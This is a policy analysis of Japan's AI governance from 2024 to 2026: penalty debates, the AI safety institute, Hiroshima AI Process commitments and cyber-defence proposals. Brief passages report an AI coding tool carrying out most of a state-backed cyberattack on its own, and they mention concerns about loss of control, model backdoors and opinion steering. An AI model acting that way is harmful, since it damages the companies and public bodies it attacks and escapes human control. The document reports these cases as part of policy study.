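Habuka attributes the change partly to events abroad. Donald Trump won the 2024 election and repealed Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, while European leaders began to doubt their own rules. At home, the LDP lost its majority in October 2024, which made ambitious bills hard to pass. Habuka also cites the complexity of AI risks and the limits of current methods for assessing advanced models. He considers the result reasonable because he thinks AI mostly amplifies existing risks.

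The American part of this explanation is convincing, except that the study group's members could not have been reacting to the repeal itself. They released their draft report in December 2024, before Trump took office, but could have been reacting to his election and his promises. The prospect of repeal was enough to damage the case for the Responsible AI draft, which had argued that Japan was falling behind its allies and had copied its seven duties from an American list.

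The other reasons are weaker. The loss of a majority may have discouraged the government from trying for penalties, but judging by the survey, a stricter bill might have been popular. Poor methods for assessing models are a good reason not to prescribe particular tests in law, but they don't justify leaving out compulsory reports, which would help officials learn what developers know.

Habuka probably also exaggerates how far the government retreated, because the government had never fully adopted the position of Taira's team. He writes that the May 2024 paper recommended new regulation of large foundation models, but the Strategy Team had only asked whether it was necessary. He also reads the interim report as rejecting rules that apply only to large models, but the group wrote that size-based criteria needed further study because smaller models were becoming highly capable.

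### Penalties return in 2026

In its second AI Basic Plan, adopted on 14 July 2026, the government promised to review the Act actively and continuously. By November a Cabinet Office working group was proposing legally binding rules. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), the first draft would require companies whose AI exceeds a certain level of performance to take safety measures and submit reports. The state could make recommendations and then issue orders backed by penalties.

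A week later the group narrowed the target to AI that could be misused for cyberattacks or for terrorism with weapons such as chemical and biological ones. The same news site reports that the group limited penalties to companies that disobey orders or fail to report, and included foreign companies. According to a Kyodo report relayed by Sina (2026), the government also wants to guard against loss of control, in which AI departs from its expected behaviour.

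The government's AI strategy panel outlined the bill on 27 November, according to *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026). *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) lists maximum penalties of 100 million yen (about $628,000) for businesses and a year in prison for individuals.

| | Responsible AI draft, 2024 | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Amendment outline, November 2026 |
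|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Designated developers of large foundation models | All businesses that develop, provide or use AI | Companies with high-performance AI, including foreign ones |
| Duties | Seven, with standards written by industry | Cooperation with government measures | Safety measures and reports of serious incidents |
| Information powers | Regular reports, further reports on demand, inspection | Studies and requests for cooperation | Compulsory reports; inspection, according to Faisal |
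| Penalties | Fines or criminal penalties, amounts undecided | None | For failing to report or disobeying orders |

The outline is much closer to the 2024 draft than to the Act it would amend. The draft was inconsistent about penalties, and the outline adopts the narrower version. The maximum fine looks small compared with the EU's 35 million euros and would mean little to a company the size of Google, so the threat of prison and the publicity of an order may matter more. Like the draft, the outline has difficulty with a developer that has nobody in Japan.

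Japan returned to penalties while Trump was still president, so the American deregulation that Habuka cites cannot have been decisive for long.

### Taira's own account

In 2025, while he was digital minister, Taira told Gakusei Shinbun that Europe emphasised regulation and that large American technology companies had volunteered to share information about AI's progress and risks with their government. He said Japan was applying existing laws and setting up a system for sharing information with these companies about high-risk areas, and that guidelines would cover the rest.

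This keeps his team's white paper's division between high-risk AI and everything else, as well as the second of the draft's seven duties, sharing information about risks. But Taira no longer mentioned the new law for extremely high-risk models that his team had requested a year earlier. That is a substantial change, because information-sharing without penalties depends on the companies' goodwill, and the draft's American scenario was meant to show how goodwill could fail in an emergency.

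It is harder to tell whether Taira had changed his mind. He belonged to the cabinet that sponsored the AI Promotion Act, so he could hardly have used an interview with a student newspaper to call for the penalties the act lacked. The draft law was also not his own text. But the white paper appeared under his chairmanship, so he had at least been willing to publish its request for a minimum of hard law.

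## Safety testing, cyber risk and international rules, 2023 to 2026

Japan's international AI policy has also relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. Taira's team wanted Japan to use its year as G7 president to help write the rules for advanced AI, while letting each country decide how to apply them. It also wanted to involve the rest of Asia and the Global South, which are outside the G7. This was a sensible plan for a country with few frontier developers and a market too small to impose rules on the world. As chair, Japan could draft a text that both Americans and Europeans would sign, though the same flexibility allowed a government to sign without changing anything at home.

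### What the Hiroshima AI Process produced

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in May 2023. In October the G7 published 11 guiding principles for organisations that develop advanced AI. It then extended them to everyone who designs, provides or uses such systems, and added a twelfth on digital literacy and on sharing information about risks such as disinformation. The principles come with a code of conduct for developers, which the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes as a voluntary guide.

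In December 2024 the G7 agreed on a questionnaire in which developers explain how they apply the code. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers. By March 2026, 25 organisations had replied, nine of them Japanese. Governments have shown more interest, and the Friends Group that Japan started for countries outside the G7 that support the process has grown to 56 countries and regions.

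Publishing the answers helps customers and researchers compare companies and notice when one breaks its word. But the companies describe their own conduct, and a careless developer can skip the questionnaire, so the 25 are probably more careful than the average developer. The process also set up no organization to test the models, so each country had to build that capacity itself.

### A safety institute that could not test frontier models

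In December 2023, the month the party issued its urgent recommendations on AI safety, Kishida ordered the creation of Japan AISI at a meeting of the AI Strategy Council. The institute opened in February 2024. The party may have led him to act sooner, but he had also joined the leaders' session of Britain's AI safety summit online in November 2023.

The government asked Japan AISI to study safety evaluation, draft evaluation standards and methods, and work with its foreign counterparts. Under the Responsible AI draft, the institute might also have received developers' compliance reports. It is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. Its director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurance group Sompo. The institute has published guides to evaluating AI and to red teaming, and it leads joint testing work in an international network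 of AI safety institutes.

In *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応*, slides from early 2026 that respond to a party proposal, Cabinet Office officials wrote that the institute lacked the people and money to build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations itself, which had limited it to producing guides for companies. It issued some work by other national laboratories under its own name, and had recently begun to pay companies such as NEC to develop tools. It did not check models for hidden backdoors or for deliberate attempts to steer users' opinions.

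The LDP's AI and web3 subcommittee called for strengthening Japan AISI in its urgent proposal of 19 December 2025, *AISIの機能強化に係る緊急提言*. It wanted developers around the world to commission the institute to evaluate their frontier models before release. The institute would at first rely on other public bodies and companies, and later do the technical work itself. The subcommittee expected both attackers and defenders to use AI, so it also wanted the institute to evaluate cybersecurity.

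The subcommittee used Britain's institute as its benchmark and asked for the staff of Japan's institute to be doubled from 30 to 60. Every ministry would send people, and those dealing with digital policy would send several. The institute could pay specialists more than civil servants earn. The Cabinet Office would share responsibility for it with the existing ministries, and would provide stable annual funding together with the economy ministry.

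| | Japan | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 31, including people with other jobs | More than 200, about 90 of them specialists | About 30 (2024) |
| Staffing goal | 60 (party); 200 (prime minister) | 300 | 80 |
| Funding | 380 million yen, fiscal 2024 supplementary budget | £100 million at the start, about 20 billion yen | $10 million in 2024, about 1.5 billion yen |
| Access to frontier models | Memorandum with Anthropic on evaluation | Privileged access to leading models | Pre-release testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others |

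All the figures in the table except the party's goal come from the Cabinet Office. The budgets cover different periods, so their ratio is only a rough guide, but the gap with Britain is clearly very large. Even 60 people would have been fewer than Britain's specialists alone.

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi set the goal of 200, more than triple the party's target, on the same day as the party's proposal. The party and government had presumably prepared the two announcements together, given the timing and the fact that the subcommittee had heard from Murakami and the Cabinet Office on 26 November. The government also planned to use an 8.8 billion yen supplementary budget for computing power, evaluation methods and other work at the institute. For frontier models, however, the budget plan refers only to studies towards evaluating them in advance.

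Access to unreleased models may be harder for Japan AISI to get than money. A developer that has already shown a model to the British and American institutes has no obvious reason to show it to Japan's as well. Japan AISI would have to offer something those institutes cannot, and Japanese-language testing is the best candidate. Its memorandum with Anthropic, signed on 29 October 2025, covers sharing information and developing evaluation tools, but its main items do not include early access to models. A tester that depends on developers to commission its work also has a reason not to upset them. A legal right to test would remove that reason.

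The proposal does not list a chair, so it is uncertain how much of it to credit to Taira. He had left the cabinet two months earlier, was chairing the subcommittee by the following spring, and has the text on his website, but this does not establish that he was chair in December.

### "Designing trust" and "AI sovereignty"

Taira was chairing the subcommittee when it completed the LDP's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) in April. The white paper, dated 19 May, proposes shifting the debate from how strict regulation should be to how a country can design trust in AI. The subcommittee recommends combining legal rules, technical controls such as model evaluation and audits, and better-informed users. It reasons that AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, will soon sign contracts and place orders, and that no law can make them safe without technical controls and informed users.

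This is true, but someone still has to decide how strict the legal rules should be. The subcommittee had moved towards hard law. It wanted the Cabinet Office to consider penalties for malicious businesses that ignore requests under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act, which covers investigations, guidance and advice. It worried that in an emergency Japan would know less than America, Europe or China, whose governments have wider powers to demand information. Almost the same fear was behind the 2024 draft law, and three of the five people who wrote the draft, Ikegai, Okada and Tonomura, belonged to the working group for the new paper.

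The subcommittee also rejected waiting for actual harm before legislating, the approach NTT had defended in 2024. It argued that AI was changing so fast that parliament should update the law before a serious accident happened. It asked only for continued study of regular safety reports from developers of socially important AI. It also called the 2024 draft the foundation of the AI Promotion Act, which overstates the draft's influence, since the Act left out its duties and penalties. The paper is good evidence that Taira was again willing to publish a case for penalties once he was out of the cabinet, six months before the government outlined its own.

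The paper also replaces the term "sovereign AI" with "AI sovereignty". The subcommittee used "sovereign AI" for the idea that a country needs its own general-purpose model, and "AI sovereignty" for having enough control over the whole chain, from chips and electricity to data and applications, to keep systems running and to bargain with suppliers. For defence, critical infrastructure, government and advanced research, Japan would secure alternatives that nobody could cut off. It would use the best foreign technology elsewhere.

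The bargaining power is supposed to come from industries that other countries need. According to the paper, Japan has 28% of the world market for chipmaking equipment and 78% of the market for photoresist, a light-sensitive coating used in making chips. This might discourage an ally from cutting Japan off over a period of years, but it is much less useful in a cyberattack that lasts a weekend. The subcommittee also continued to support domestic models, backing a project with a budget of 387.3 billion yen for fiscal 2026 to build a foundation model for robots and other machines. By 2027, the model is supposed to match the world's top models as a basis for AI agents.

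### Claude Mythos and the cyber proposals

In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its new model, Claude Mythos, could find large numbers of unknown vulnerabilities in major software. It gave only a limited number of companies and groups access to the model. Taira, who by then also ran the LDP's cybersecurity headquarters, learned from news reports that the US government had discussed the danger with Anthropic and financial institutions. His headquarters responded with an emergency proposal to the Japanese government.

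In Jiji Press' *Japan's Mythos Response "Must Involve Big Tech"* (2026), an interview published on the date of the white paper, Taira said the government would start with banks, because attackers are especially likely to target them, and then turn to critical infrastructure as a whole. The National Cybersecurity Office and Japan AISI would support the financial regulator. This was a demanding role for Japan AISI, which a few months earlier had been unable to evaluate models itself.

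"We must involve Big Tech," Taira told Jiji Press. A senior Anthropic official had promised him whatever cooperation the company could give. He was confident that OpenAI and Google would help too, because the LDP had built trust with the companies since setting up its AI team, and because Japan had chosen to be AI-friendly while the European Union regulated extensively. He also said that some earlier models had similar abilities, so Japan could start looking for weaknesses without Mythos, though this implies that attackers didn't need Mythos either.

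As minister, Taira had told parliament that AI would one day fight AI. In November 2025, a month after he left office, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its coding tool to attack companies and government bodies, and that the AI had carried out most of the attack itself. Taira discussed the case a year later in the first part of an interview with the business magazine Toyo Keizai (2026), pointing out that after the first instruction the AI had decided for itself how to continue.

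By the autumn of 2026, a series of data leaks had alarmed the Japanese public. 日本時事新聞 reported that on 13 October the party's AI and digital headquarters, led by Takuya Hirai, questioned Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about AI-run attacks, and that Hirai considered it extremely likely that the recent attackers had used AI. Taira's cybersecurity headquarters completed a broader proposal a week later and took it to Takaichi on 23 October.

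The proposal warned of "saturation attacks", in which AI exploits weaknesses in so many systems at once that defenders cannot keep up. According to 日本時事新聞, its main request was for a cyber response headquarters led from the prime minister's office. The National Cybersecurity Office would open direct lines to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and use AI to inspect government systems. The government would pay top specialists market rates. Taira told Toyo Keizai that the situation resembled the start of the Covid pandemic or a major earthquake, when the government sets up a headquarters as a matter of course.

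The party also asked for study of two measures that would affect ordinary people much more. One was making the My Number card compulsory, which would go well beyond Taira's earlier campaign for the card. The other was using data about purely domestic communications to prevent attacks, if the foreign-related data that the law already allows proved insufficient. Both may help against intruders who steal passwords or hide behind Japanese servers, but they are large steps to take in response to an emergency.

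The government announced an emergency package worth 10 billion yen on 6 November, according to ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026), an Associated Press report. By the end of the month, the economy ministry was to form a "top gun" team that would use AI to find weaknesses, working with technology companies and the AI developers of friendly nations. Other teams would help companies during and after attacks.

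Like Taira's proposal, the package involves specialists, uses AI for defence and relies on foreign developers. But two weeks is a short time to design such a package from scratch, and some of the work was already under way. The communications minister answered the proposal on the day Takaichi received it, and pointed to two expert panels that his ministry had set up before the party finished writing it. Takaichi's office recorded that she had received the proposal but did not give her reply on the headquarters or the card.

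### Does Japan's safety depend on foreign goodwill?

The obvious objection to Taira's approach is that Japan would be relying on an American company to help defend its banks and power stations, and the company could withdraw that help. The government would also learn about the risks largely from the developers. The white paper asks officials to collect the safety reports that companies publish with their models, but the companies choose what to include in those reports.

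Taira partly concedes this. He told Jiji Press that the risks had spread into diplomacy and security, which companies cannot judge, and that the prime minister's office needed to work with the White House. He expected developers to offer their most dangerous models only to trusted partners, and wanted Japan to join with like-minded countries to avoid being left out and to strengthen its bargaining position. Toyo Keizai summed up his view in the headline to the last part of its November interview: the government can now work closely with the American frontier companies if something happens.

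Going through the White House reasonably answers the criticism that Japan has no one to contact. It answers the criticism about dependence less well, because Japan would still rely on foreign goodwill, though of a different kind. An American president seeking trade concessions from Japan could make access to a model part of the deal. The binding rules that the Japanese government outlined in November would help with information, since they would also cover foreign companies, but requiring companies to report risks would not oblige them to let Japanese defenders use the model.

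Japan has few better choices in the short run than relying on American AI companies. A domestic model good enough to replace the American ones is years away at best, and refusing the companies' help would leave the banks worse off. A more useful precaution would be to have several suppliers and enough skilled people at Japan AISI to check their claims. The party has asked for both, but until they exist, Japan depends heavily on Taira's personal relations with the companies.

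### Why Taira wants China included

On 12 June 2026 Taira gave a speech on international AI rules at the Interop technology fair near Tokyo. The Boston Global Forum, which hosted the session, only paraphrases the speech in its newsletter *From Hiroshima to the AI Age* (2026). The newsletter also quotes a line about rules that "bind only half the world", but it doesn't name the speaker, so the line may not be Taira's.

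According to the organiser's paraphrase, Taira named four dangers that no country can manage alone: cyberattacks, biological weapons, AI systems that evolve by themselves, and loss of human control. He said that if only the West tightened its rules, others would advance without limits, creating imbalance instead of safety. He wanted international governance modelled on the control of nuclear weapons, with China taking part.

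A month earlier he had told Jiji Press that Japan must not be overtaken by AI from countries that do not share its values. The two positions are compatible. The United States and the Soviet Union competed for decades while agreeing to limit their arsenals, and their fear of each other gave them more reason to negotiate.

The nuclear comparison is weaker on enforcement. Inspectors can count missiles and track uranium, but anyone who has a model's files can copy them. The DeepSeek release of early 2025, while Taira was digital minister, showed the difficulty, because no government can recall weights that are already public. An agreement that included China could at least address such a model before its release.

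Any government could also use Taira's argument that Western rules are dangerous without China to put off its own rules until Beijing agrees. He does not seem to intend this, since only weeks earlier his subcommittee had called for penalties to be considered. As long as American companies build the most capable models, regulating those companies would cover much of the danger even if China stayed out.

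Other powers besides China have been reluctant to agree to international rules. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to endorse a joint statement backed by more than 60 countries and regions, including Japan. China sent a vice-premier to the summit and has since proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai, which would give it a forum of its own.

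Japan wants to host one of these summits in 2028, but it sent only parliamentary vice-ministers, a fairly junior rank, to the first three that met in person or partly in person. The white paper also calls for Japan to lead talks between governments on auditing especially powerful models and on containing one that becomes a threat, which goes well beyond the voluntary code of 2023.

The G7 has begun to move in that direction. Its digital ministers discussed frontier AI at an online meeting on 20 October 2026, and the chair's statement listed a high-level expert group as an option, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). China is not in the G7, so such a group would not by itself bring about the talks that Taira called for in June.
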